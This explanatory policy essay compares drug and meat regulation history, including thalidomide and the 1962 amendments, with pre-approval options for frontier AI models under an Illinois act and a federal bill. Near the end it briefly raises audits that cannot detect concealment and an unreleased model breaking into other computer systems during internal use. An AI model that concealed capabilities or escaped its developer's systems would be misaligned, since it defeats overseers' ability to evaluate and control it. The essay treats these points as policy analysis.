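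In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, began using that power against thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Each time she found the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the clock restarted. The delay lasted until doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's positive approval and evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked.

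The practical difference between these laws is what happened if officials did nothing.

| Law | What the government needed to see before sale | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | Each carcass | The packer could not sell across state lines |
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Nothing | The company could sell |
| Drug law of 1938 | Evidence of safety | The company could sell after a waiting period |
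| Drug amendments of 1962 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | The company could not sell |
| Illinois act, 2026 | Nothing about safety | The company can release the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Nothing about safety | The company could release the model |

On this measure, both AI texts resemble the 1906 food and drug law more than the meat inspection law. The federal bill calls for weighing benefits against risks, as the drug regulator does, but does not include that regulator's power to withhold approval.

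The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examined the drug model in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Its most useful point is that requiring approval before sale produces information. A drug company runs expensive trials because it can't sell the drug without them, and a regulator has much less leverage once a product is on sale. Similarly, an AI developer that needed approval would have a strong reason to pay for better tests, and the lack of good tests is the main weakness of every audit rule discussed here. Regulators could also block the release of dangerous weights, which no later penalty can undo.

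The study also notes that the FDA's methods fit AI imperfectly. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it is unclear what its developer would have to prove. A regulator could limit approval to catastrophic risks, as the audit laws do, but it would still have to estimate whether the danger is 1 percent or 10 percent.

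Requiring the government to approve every AI release would also cause delays. The FDA generally aims to decide on a new drug in ten months to a year, and a frontier model might be obsolete by then. An AI review could be faster, but it would find less. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a first-level audit, which can't detect concealment, takes a few weeks and a second-level audit takes months. The government would have to choose between a quick examination that proves little and a slower one that keeps useful products from people who need them.

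The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing a fixed test into law, but a weaker one against letting an official block a model's release, since the official could change the tests. There are also options between transparency alone and a veto over every release. The Next Web reports that OpenAI asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which could mean a government veto or only a test that the company must run before release. A law could reserve the veto for the few models whose first tests look alarming and for those whose weights the developer intends to publish.

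Even a strict approval law could miss some of the danger from AI if it applied only to sales. Meat inspectors could wait at the end of the killing line because an uninspected carcass was harmless until somebody ate it, and an unapproved drug in a company's storeroom harms hardly anyone. But thieves could steal an unreleased AI model, or the model could break into other computer systems while the company's own engineers were using it. The Illinois act requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from such internal use, normally every three months, and the federal emergency power would also cover internal use.
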